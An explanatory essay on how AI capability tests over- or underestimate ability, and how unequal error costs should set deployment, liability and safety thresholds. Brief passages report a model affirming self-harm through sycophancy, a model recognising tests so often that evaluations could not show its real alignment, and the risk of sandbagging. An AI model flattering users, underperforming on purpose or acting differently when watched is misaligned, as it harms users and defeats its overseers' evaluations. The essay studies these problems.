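# Overestimating and underestimating AI capability: which errors matter for deployment, liability and hazard thresholds

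## Two kinds of error and three kinds of decision

An AI system's capability is what it can do with specified tools, prompts and users. People estimate it mostly from tests, and use the estimates to decide whether to deploy the system, who should be liable for harm it causes, and whether it is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. An overestimate is higher than the system's true capability for the use in question, and an underestimate is lower. The same estimate can be too high for one use and too low for another.

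Suppose a general-purpose model answers 85% of the questions on a biomedical exam correctly, and three parties consider that score. A hospital buyer wants to know whether the model will help the doctors and nurses on her wards. A judge hearing a lawsuit over bad advice the model gave a patient has to work out what the seller and the hospital could reasonably have expected of it. A safety team at the company that built the model wants to know whether someone with no training could use it to make a pathogen. The buyer should worry that the score overstates how useful the model will be on her wards, while the safety team should worry that it understates what the model can do.

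The buyer makes a deployment decision about whether to let a system do or assist real work, such as diagnosis, legal drafting or screening job applicants. The judge makes a liability decision about who is legally responsible for harm from a system, as regulators and legislators also do. The safety team makes a hazard-threshold decision about whether a model has reached a level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger safeguards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises test designers to state which decision a score should inform, and for which population, before treating a difference in scores as a difference in capability.

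### How a test score goes wrong

The 85% comes from a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks for comparing systems. One well-studied example, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model reads a description of a bug or missing feature, looks at the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change passes only if it gets through tests that the model never sees.

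OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and had abandoned it by February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The scores were wrong in both directions. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. Such flaws lower scores, while contamination, which means that a model met the test questions or answers during training, raises them. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, for at least some tasks. The 82 flawed problems made up about a sixth of the whole test, so a model that had never seen the answers would have trouble scoring much above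 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. At that level, a gain of a point or two may come as much from memorization as from skill.

Even a clean test can overestimate a system's ability if its tasks are narrower than the job. A model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, for example, may not be able to fix 60% of real bugs. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study of this problem by the evaluation group METR (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. They also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted, so METR scaled its results against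 that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. They rejected some changes over style and others because the change broke something else or did not fix the bug.

The agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may well do better. METR also declines to call the gap a limit on capability, since each agent had a single try and no feedback, which is not how human programmers work. (It looked for the opposite fault too, good changes that the tests rejected, and found it in one issue out of 27. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from problems it picked because a model kept failing them.)

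Both cases raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers on this point for *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They warn that if a test of "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score on it may be irrelevant or misleading. Incentives to score well make the problem worse because, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Their example is a model that always guesses, which raises its score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it a worse adviser to a clinician.

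*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, cites a study in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people did when working with it. One reason is overreliance, where users accept wrong output that they should have checked or rejected. Fluent, confident wording encourages this. The report also describes models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so our hospital buyer could not detect such a problem from the 85%.

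Underestimates of AI capability mostly come from weak elicitation, which means testers put too little effort into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, settings and extra training. The most striking example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. On a cybersecurity benchmark, it exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. Another group then gave the same model better scaffolding (supporting software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An agent can also fail because of trivial obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA or a website's rate limit, that a human helper could clear in seconds.

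Testing an older or cheaper model has a similar effect, at least when readers take the result to be about "AI". *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a large audit of academic papers, found that the typical paper tests a model well behind the best one available at the time, and that papers often omit whether the model had tools or a reasoning mode switched on. It also illustrates how small handicaps compound. If nine separate choices each reduced performance by a tenth, only 39% would be left. This calculation assumes the choices are independent, which they are not, but the direction of the effect, toward underestimating capability, is clear enough.

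### Typical use and the ceiling

All these errors are harder to handle because there are at least two measures of performance that a test could be trying to approximate. Typical-use performance is how well ordinary users do with a system in practice. Ceiling performance is the best result a skilled, determined user could get from it. Benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks run on a small budget, which doesn't measure either one.

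A 95% success rate may be too low for a hospital ward, while a 5% success rate may be enough for an attacker. A model that gets each case right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of getting through fifty cases without a mistake. If a model fails 95% of the time at some dangerous task, a patient attacker who tries fifty times has about a 92% chance of at least one success. The second calculation assumes that the tries are independent and, more importantly, that the attacker can tell which one worked. That is often easy with software but may not be with a laboratory protocol.

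Kapoor and colleagues draw the same distinction between average and best-case performance, and argue that benchmarks measure best-case performance badly because hard, expensive trials can't be repeated hundreds of times. They gave an agent one long, real task, which was to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and most of the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The result is good evidence that an agent can do the task but, as the authors acknowledge, little evidence of how often it would succeed.

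Deployment decisions depend mostly on performance in typical use. A hospital will get the results that its own tired, busy staff get, and a prompt known only to the vendor's engineers won't help it. Hazard-threshold decisions depend mostly on the best performance anyone can get from the system, since the worry is about the one user who tries hardest.

Both cases have exceptions. A hospital chatbot open to the public will have users who try to break it. For biological weapons, a central question is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. If the feared attacker is a novice, what novices typically manage with the model matters a good deal, and an expert's best result may overstate the danger. Liability fits neither case neatly. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for a harm may be spread over the model's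 developer, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user. Each of them may have relied on a different estimate.

A safety team can miss a dangerous model by treating it as safe, or raise a false alarm by treating a safe model as dangerous. Reading uncertain evidence conservatively means trying to avoid the more harmful error, and the size of the adjustment depends on how much worse that error is than the other. The hospital buyer should usually assume that a model is less capable than its score suggests, and the safety team should usually assume that it is more capable. Some developers have gone as far as adopting a rule-out standard, which requires safeguards unless the developer can show that a model is clearly below a threshold. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would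 help novices build biological weapons.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most risk evaluations as "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks", because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on how badly the system can behave. "Conservatively" here means that the estimates are low, whereas a safety engineer would use the word for cautious estimates, which err toward overstating risk.

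### Able, reliable, inclined

Being able to do a task is different from doing it reliably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of customer service and one of general assistant work, repeating every task five times. One of their measures of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that both score 60% can differ widely on this measure. One that solves the same six tasks in ten every time has a consistency of 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a consistency of 0.04. A deployer could use the first by giving it only the tasks it can do, but it is hard to know how to use the second, which can fail on any task.

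Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little. This finding comes from two benchmarks, each with one software set-up, which is a narrow base for a general claim. Even so, an agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but, as Rabanser and colleagues put it, an "unacceptable autonomous system".

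A system's tendency to do something, which the safety literature calls its propensity, is separate from its ability to do it. Nobody doubted that OpenAI's GPT-4o could agree with people, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the company's tests in April 2025 missed how readily it did so, to the point of affirming self-harm in some users. Propensity is hard to test because some models now recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the evaluations could not give reliable evidence about the model's real alignment. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, which would make measurements of ability unreliable too.

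### The evaluation gap and the two camps

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They think it is fairly well known that tests often overstate what a system can do in practice, but they are much less sure whether tests overstate or understate risk. Cybersecurity tests can overstate ability because of contamination. They can also understate danger when testers fail to draw out what a model can do, or when the model gets stuck on something a human partner would handle easily.

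For biological and chemical weapons, they write that it is "unclear whether these evaluations under- or overestimate risk". Law and ethics keep researchers from testing work on real weapons, so they use harmless stand-ins, such as growing a low-risk bacterium. Some developers withhold their results. Tests also tend to examine one tool at a time, while a real plot might combine several, which would make the tests underestimate the risk. But a high score on virology questions may overstate it, because answering them well does nothing to get the user the equipment or the regulated materials. Nobody has yet worked out how far these errors offset each other.

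People who worry about these errors fall roughly into two camps. Critics in AI ethics focus on products that do not work as companies claim, a case that Deborah Raji and colleagues have made at length. More recently, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) described many benchmarks as "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". These critics are concerned with harm already happening to people such as patients and job applicants when someone trusts a system because of its score.

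Safety evaluators stress dangers that tests fail to reveal. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one, because there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has elicited the model's best performance. They concede that the problem is milder when the threat is human misuse, because testers then only have to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do, a demanding but definite standard. With a model that pursues its own aims, the limit is whatever the model can do for itself, which testers may never see.

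The obvious weakness of that argument is that no test result could ever count against it. The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sensibly argues that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. The critics can err too, because a habit of discounting impressive results can turn into what the researcher Samuel Bowman calls underclaiming. The camps also overlap. Sayash Kapoor, who has spent much of his career examining inflated claims about AI, helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and his work on open-world evaluations includes co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

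## How unequal costs decide which error to guard against

Two people can look at the same test result, agree about how uncertain it is, and still be right to act on it in opposite ways if mistakes would harm them to different degrees. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has one simple rule for yes/no choices, such as whether to deploy a model, and another for choosing a single figure to plan with.

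### Yes/no choices

Our safety team has to decide whether to put strong safeguards on a new model. It thinks there is a probability p that the model is dangerous enough to need them. Adding them to a harmless model is a false alarm with cost A, mostly engineering time and legitimate users turned away. Leaving them off a dangerous model is a miss with cost B. Suppose for now that a correct decision costs nothing.

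If the team adds safeguards, it loses A only when the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. If it leaves them off, its expected cost is p × B. Adding safeguards is the cheaper option when

(1 − p) × A < p × B,

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B).

The team should add the safeguards when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The team can therefore be right to add the safeguards even if it believes the model is probably harmless.

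For the hospital buyer, acting means deploying the model, and p is the probability that the model is good enough. If a bad deployment is nine times as bad as turning down a good model, her cut-off is 9/10, so she should deploy the model only if she is at least 90% sure it is good enough.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a paper on building the costs of errors into machine-learned classifiers, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, which annoys the customer. It earns 2% on an honest payment it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. For a $1,000 payment, wrongly refusing leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving, while wrongly approving leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusing. The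 bank should therefore refuse once the chance of fraud passes 40/1,060, or about 4%. For a $50 payment, the threshold is about 23%.

In this example, correct decisions also have costs and benefits. The formula still works if A and B are the differences between the wrong choice and the right one in the same situation. Elkan warns that people often mistakenly measure a missed gain from one baseline and a loss from another. He recommends a single baseline, the decision-maker's position before the decision. For a hospital, that is the care its patients get without the model.

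### Choosing a single figure

Sometimes the buyer first needs an estimate, such as how many cases the model will handle correctly each week, so that she can work out how many nurses to keep for the rest. Suppose tests suggest that the model succeeds on 60% of tasks, and that the remaining uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The true rate then has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 50% and 70%. Suppose also that losses grow in proportion to the error, with a loss of k_o for each point of overestimate and k_u for each point of underestimate.

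Take any planning figure and raise it by one point. If the truth lies below the figure, the change makes an overestimate worse and costs k_o. If the truth lies above it, the change shrinks an underestimate and saves k_u. Let F be the probability that the truth lies below the figure. Raising the figure pays as long as (1 − F) × k_u is greater than F × k_o, and stops paying when the two are equal, which happens at

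F = k_u / (k_u + k_o).

The best figure is therefore the value with that much probability below it, which statisticians call a quantile. With equal costs, it is the median. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, a paper on judging single-number predictions, credits the result to work from the 1960s, including a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer. A newspaper seller can use the same calculation to decide how many copies to stock, since an unsold copy and a missed sale cost different amounts.

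The hospital and the safety team agree about the evidence, and both start from an estimate of 0.60. If overestimating costs the hospital nine times as much as underestimating, the formula gives 1/10, so its buyer should plan with the 10th percentile, which is 1.28 standard deviations below the estimate, or about 0.47. If underestimating costs the safety team 19 times as much as overestimating, the formula gives 19/20, so the team should plan with the 95th percentile, or about 0.76.

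The two formulas lead to the same decisions. Suppose the safety team's policy calls for safeguards on any model with a true success rate above 0.75. On the bell curve there is about a 7% chance of that, which is over the team's 5% cut-off, so it adds the safeguards. Comparing the 95th percentile, 0.76, with 0.75 gives the same answer, because the true rate has by definition a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. If the hospital needs a success rate of at least 0.50, the chance that the model meets it is about 84%, which is less than the 90% the hospital wants. The 10th percentile, 0.47, is also below the required 0.50.

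Assuming that losses grow in proportion to the error is a simplification. A hospital that overestimates a model by twenty points may suffer far more than twice the damage of a ten-point mistake. Gneiting also considers losses that grow with the square of the error. With the same nine-to-one and nineteen-to-one weights, the planning figures would then be about 0.51 and 0.71, so the adjustments would go in the same direction but be smaller.

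### When the hospital should read the score upwards

In a hospital with plenty of doctors, rejecting a good model does little harm, because patients see a doctor anyway. But if the manager of a remote clinic with no doctor underestimates the model and doesn't use it, some patients get no advice at all.

Suppose this raises the cost of underestimating from 1 to 27 while the cost of overestimating stays at 9. The formula now gives 27/36, so the clinic should plan with the 75th percentile, about 0.67, which is above its best estimate of 0.60. Its cut-off for deploying falls from 90% to 25%, so an 84% chance that the model is good enough now easily justifies deployment. The clinic should plan above its best estimate only when underestimating costs more than 9. If it costs exactly 9, the clinic should use 0.60.

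These costs are invented, and in a real clinic both could rise. Without a doctor, nobody on site can catch the model's mistakes, which also makes overreliance more dangerous. So the absence of a doctor is a reason to recalculate, but it won't always reverse the answer.

A safety team can also have reason to use a low estimate of capability instead of a high one. For example, a proposed safeguard on a model that is good at finding software flaws might also block the people who defend hospitals and banks against attack. If a false alarm did three times as much harm as a miss, the team should use the 25th percentile, or about 0.53.

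| Decision | Cost of underestimating | Cost of overestimating | Percentile to use | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with doctors | 1 | 9 | 10th | 0.47 |
| Clinic with no doctor | 27 | 9 | 75th | 0.67 |
| Safety team, severe misuse | 19 | 1 | 95th | 0.76 |
| Safety team, safeguards that block defenders | 1 | 3 | 25th | 0.53 |

Medical cases fall on both sides of 0.60 here, and so do safety-testing cases. Whether the conservative reading is the higher or the lower one depends on the costs of the two errors, and the field is only a rough guide to the likely costs.

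### Who should weigh the costs?

Someone has to judge how bad each error would be, and philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether it should be the person who does the measuring. They call the topic inductive risk, meaning the chance of being wrong when you accept or reject a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be, he wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and much less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to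 be, before the first atomic bomb test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had put the question to themselves in that form.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He said that a scientist who reports that a probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment.

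Three years later, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. It imagines similar tests on a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates, each giving the same probability that the batch is good. We might accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, as Rudner would expect. But the hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, so a single decision about whether to accept it will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would be too strict for all the other uses. Jeffrey concluded that a scientist should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each apply their own costs.

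Jeffrey replied to Rudner's regress that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. This reply is fairly thin. Jeffrey himself listed Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

Jeffrey's example of a vaccine that might be given to children or to animals applies closely to AI testing. One evaluation of a general-purpose model goes to hospital buyers, safety teams, judges and journalists. Because their costs of error differ, a verdict of "capable" or "safe" cannot suit all of them, but an estimate reported with its uncertainty can. Rudner's objection, that reporting a probability means accepting a further hypothesis about that probability, seems less worrying in practice, because testers can also report how unsure they are about the uncertainty.

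The harder problem for Jeffrey is that the consequences of error affect research before there is any probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows this with studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A false positive makes dioxins look more harmful than they are and tends to lead to too much regulation, while a false negative tends to lead to too little. With a given test, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so no choice of standard is neutral.

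Douglas found the same thing in how researchers recorded their data. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study at Dow Chemical, in which pathologists counted tumours on slides of rat livers. Other pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the three counts differed. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree on how to classify some of the growths and settled the matter by majority vote. The livers of the heavily dosed rats showed visible damage, so hiding the dose from the experts would not have worked, and anyone judging a borderline slide knew which way the decision would push the result.

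Interpretation made the largest difference. Countries that assumed dioxin had a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed it had none. The study used 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect a rise of one percentage point in cancer, so the data did not settle which assumption was right.

AI evaluators face borderline cases too. In the App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, the agent published its app after one avoidable human intervention. Someone asking whether the agent can be left alone should probably count that as a failure, but someone worried about what a determined person could do with it should count it as a success. The evaluator also has to choose how many attempts to allow and which tools to supply. Reporting a probability therefore does not remove the value judgments, though publishing these choices at least lets readers redo the count.

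Later philosophers have mostly kept the argument in modified form. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's reasoning but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that some versions of the argument fail but maintain that research involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. The two formulas above illustrate their point, since they turn costs into a cut-off but do not establish what those costs are.

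### Objections to reading one score both ways

A hospital can read a best estimate of 60% low while a safety team reads it high without applying a double standard, because both start from the same estimate and use the same formula. Either would switch sides if its costs changed, as the clinic did. A fair test of whether somebody is applying the principle or a prejudice is to ask what costs would make them read the score the other way. A company that quoted the top of the range to its customers and the bottom to its regulators would be much more open to the charge of a double standard, and it would be incautious both times.

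Part of the gap between the two readings comes from what each group wants to measure, not from costs. The hospital wants to know how the model performs in typical use, and the safety team wants to know the most the model can do. Suppose busy nurses would succeed on 45% of tasks with the model, and a skilled and patient user on 80%. A test result of 60% is then too high for the hospital and too low for the safety team, and both are correcting an inaccurate measurement when they adjust it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating the results of dangerous-capability tests as lower bounds and also keeping a safety margin. If the result really is a lower bound, the true value is much more likely to lie above 0.60 than below it, so a bell curve centred on 0.60 is the wrong shape and 0.76 would be too low.

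A better objection is that adjusting for costs will corrupt the estimate, and this does happen if testers do the adjusting. Suppose a cautious tester, thinking of hospitals, publishes 0.47 instead of 0.60 without mentioning the change. A hospital buyer who then makes her own adjustment gets 0.34, roughly the half-percentile of the original curve. That is far too cautious, because it would make sense only if overestimating were about 190 times as costly as underestimating, and she thinks it is nine times as costly. The safety team adds its usual margin to 0.47 and gets 0.64, well under its 0.75 threshold, so it leaves the safeguards off a model it meant to catch.

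The remedy, proposed by Jeffrey, is to publish the estimate and its uncertainty without adjustment and to state the costs separately. Douglas's distinction helps with the judgments that remain inside the test. She allows values an indirect role in deciding how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of a mistake, but does not allow them to count as evidence. An evaluator may run extra trials because a miss would be terrible, but that does not justify recording a failed trial as a success.

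People who are free to choose their costs can also justify nearly any figure. Gneiting shows how much depends on an unstated choice by simulating 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A statistician knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true average, an optimist said 5 every day, and a pessimist said 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a lower average absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had a lower relative error (0.87 against 0.97). The statistician knew the most but lost on both measures because nobody had told her which kind of error counted. Gneiting recommends announcing the loss function, or the quantile, before anyone makes a forecast.

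Decision-makers can do the same with AI. For example, a hospital can write down its cost ratio before it sees a vendor's results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a procedure in which developers set thresholds for dangerous capability and map them to test scores, typically to argue that a model falls below them and needs no mitigations. A developer that uses a test this way benefits from a low score, so it is more important to fix the margin in advance. A rule-out standard does this by making the margin part of the rule.

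Planning figures leave little room for manipulation. With a standard deviation of 0.10, raising the cost ratio from 9:1 to 99:1 lowers the hospital's figure only from 0.47 to 0.37. Yes/no decisions about rare disasters leave much more room, because the same change moves the safety team's cut-off from 10% to 1%, and honest people can disagree about which side of the cut-off a model falls on.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule, known as minimax, that ignores the ratio of costs and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey objected that anyone who follows it acts as if nature were a malicious opponent who knows exactly what they fear. He thought it "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general rule, but granted that it was sometimes appropriate and that nobody had explained when. Misuse of AI might be one of the better candidates for the rule, because a person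 looking for a weapon, unlike ice or a virus, does choose the model and method that will do the most harm. But even a malicious person has limited skill and money, and a team that assumed otherwise would end up withholding every model.

### When the probabilities are guesses

All of this assumes that somebody has a usable probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has one for the largest risks. They consider the ways a forecaster could justify an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers use records of similar past events, but here there are none. Astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but there is no equivalent theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a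 forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. After the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the highest quarter of the AI experts' estimates were still at least 100 times the lowest quarter of the specialist forecasters' estimates.

It is also very hard to tell from a forecaster's track record whether she exaggerates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

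Their criticism seriously weakens the yes/no formula in these cases. With a cut-off of 5%, an expert who estimates 12% should act and one who estimates 0.25% should not, and the formula can't show which estimate is right. Assuming a larger harm doesn't help either. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.1% and both experts should act. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. A large enough loss on one side would justify any policy.

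Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people who want to restrict AI development bear the burden of proof, and that governments should prefer policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting under the essay replied that, given the uncertainty, policies ought to be helpful if the risk is high too. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restriction amounts to claiming that wrongly restricting is worse than wrongly permitting. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a separate reason, that a liberal state owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom. That reason has more force against a ban on open models than against a company's decision to test its own product for another month.

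The objection is much weaker for the capabilities that evaluators can measure. An evaluator can run a task two hundred times and count the successes, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on particular benchmarks. The width of the curve is still a guess. A standard deviation of 0.10 might describe the random variation in a test well but leave out whatever better elicitation would reveal, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo. If the standard deviation were 0.20, the hospital's figure would be 0.34 and the safety team's would be 0.93. Both would then have good reason to look for a decision that depends less on the standard deviation.

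### Decisions that can be undone

Jeffrey gives the example of skating on a frozen lake. If you think the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, you can express that exactly in a bet by choosing the odds. You can't express it by skating, because you can't choose to fall in only part way. Some AI decisions are like the bet, in that the decision-maker can commit a little at a time, while others are all or nothing, like skating.

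A hospital can try a model on one ward with a doctor checking each answer. Suppose a bad deployment loses 9 units over a year and turning down a good model for the year loses 1. If the staff would notice the problem within a month and could switch the model off, the loss from a bad deployment is only 0.75. The minimum probability that the model is good needed to justify deployment then falls from 90% to 0.75/1.75, or about 43%, without any new evidence about the model. This holds only if the staff do notice and nobody suffers a permanent injury in that month. An employer who uses a model to screen job applicants may never learn about the good candidates it rejected, so its deployment is harder to correct than it looks.

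For hazardous models the reverse is usually true. A company can lift a safeguard next month if it turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't recall the copies of a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). That is a reason to lean towards safeguards at first, even for a team that considers the two errors about equally bad. But delay also causes irreversible harm, because a patient who needed the model's help this month gets nothing from a release next year.

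Reversibility also partly addresses the complaint about guesswork. A policy that can be easily undone needs less justification at the start, because a mistaken probability does less damage. Reversibility does not help with a single catastrophic event, because undoing the policy afterwards would be too late.

### What another test is worth

Waiting for better evidence is often a third option, and the costs in the yes/no formula also show roughly what that evidence is worth. For the safety team, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 19. If the team thinks there is a 5% chance of danger, adding safeguards and leaving them off both have an expected cost of 0.95, so a perfect test, which would prevent both mistakes, is worth up to 0.95. At a 50% chance of danger, the team should add safeguards even without the test, which would save at most 0.5. At a 1% chance, it would leave them off, and the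 test would save at most 0.19. A test is worth most to people who are close to their cut-off. The safety team therefore gains most from testing a model that is probably safe, and the hospital buyer, with her 90% cut-off, gains most from testing one that is probably good enough.

A result that could not change the decision is worth nothing by this calculation, however accurate it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly argues that the value of dangerous-capability tests depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override accurate results. It adds that the risks of a deployment may change when someone connects the system to more powerful tools or offers it to different users. So a test worth running for one release may need repeating for the next.

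Real tests are imperfect, and one result is often more reliable than the other. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, reports an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. On this view, a cheap quiz can clear weak models, and only those that do well on it need an expensive trial with real novices. This is a sensible way to save money, but it works only if the testers got the model to perform at its best.

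Better tests can reduce both misses and false alarms, which changing the cut-off cannot do, but they are expensive. Douglas cites a price of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats. Larger groups would have cost more, so the researchers had to choose between the two errors.

### Gaps in testing

A safety team whose tests find no sign of danger still has to work out how reassuring that is. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and assumes that AI systems move up it over time. Evaluators have tests aimed at different levels, and each stretch of the scale has a test sensitivity r, which is high where the tests are good and low where they are sparse. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has revealed,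 so it can be too low but never too high.

If the true level has reached y, and the threshold that worries everyone is y*, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is

1 − exp(−R),

where R is the total sensitivity between y* and y (the integral of r over that stretch). With a constant r it is just r × (y − y*). Tests below the threshold contribute nothing to R, and neither do tests for levels that the system hasn't reached.

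Bova and his co-authors set the danger threshold at level 5 and compare two testing programmes, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. When the system is one level past the threshold, the stronger programme has an 86% chance of having detected the crossing, and the weaker one 39%. If danger rises one level per period, the average delay before detection is 0.5 periods for the stronger programme and about 1.5 for the weaker one, counting only the cases where the crossing is detected. When the system reaches level 10, there is still a chance of just under 10% that the weaker programme has missed the crossing.

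They then lower test sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. This barely affects the stronger programme because it has a full step of good tests just past the threshold, and its chance of missing the crossing altogether is about 10%. For the weaker programme, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies in the low-sensitivity region, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

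These figures can determine whether the probability that a model has crossed the threshold falls above or below the 5% cut-off. Suppose a safety team initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed the threshold, and every test comes back clean. If the tests would have caught a crossing 90% of the time, the probability falls to 2.4%, and the team can leave the safeguards off. If the team ran fewer tests and would have caught a crossing only 60% of the time, the probability falls to 9%, and the team should add the safeguards, even though the test results and the costs of each error are the same.

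Where evaluators should concentrate their tests depends on what they want to learn. If they test only near the current level of AI, their estimates fall further and further behind, but if they test only around a distant threshold, they can't track the trend and may be unprepared when systems get there. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between the two. They show that starting late requires more resources, because evaluators must reach the same sensitivity in less time and with less idea of which levels to test. They expect competition between developers to make this worse. A company that invests heavily in tests at first and then cuts back under commercial pressure will have accurate estimates for a while, then a sudden gap near the levels that matter most.

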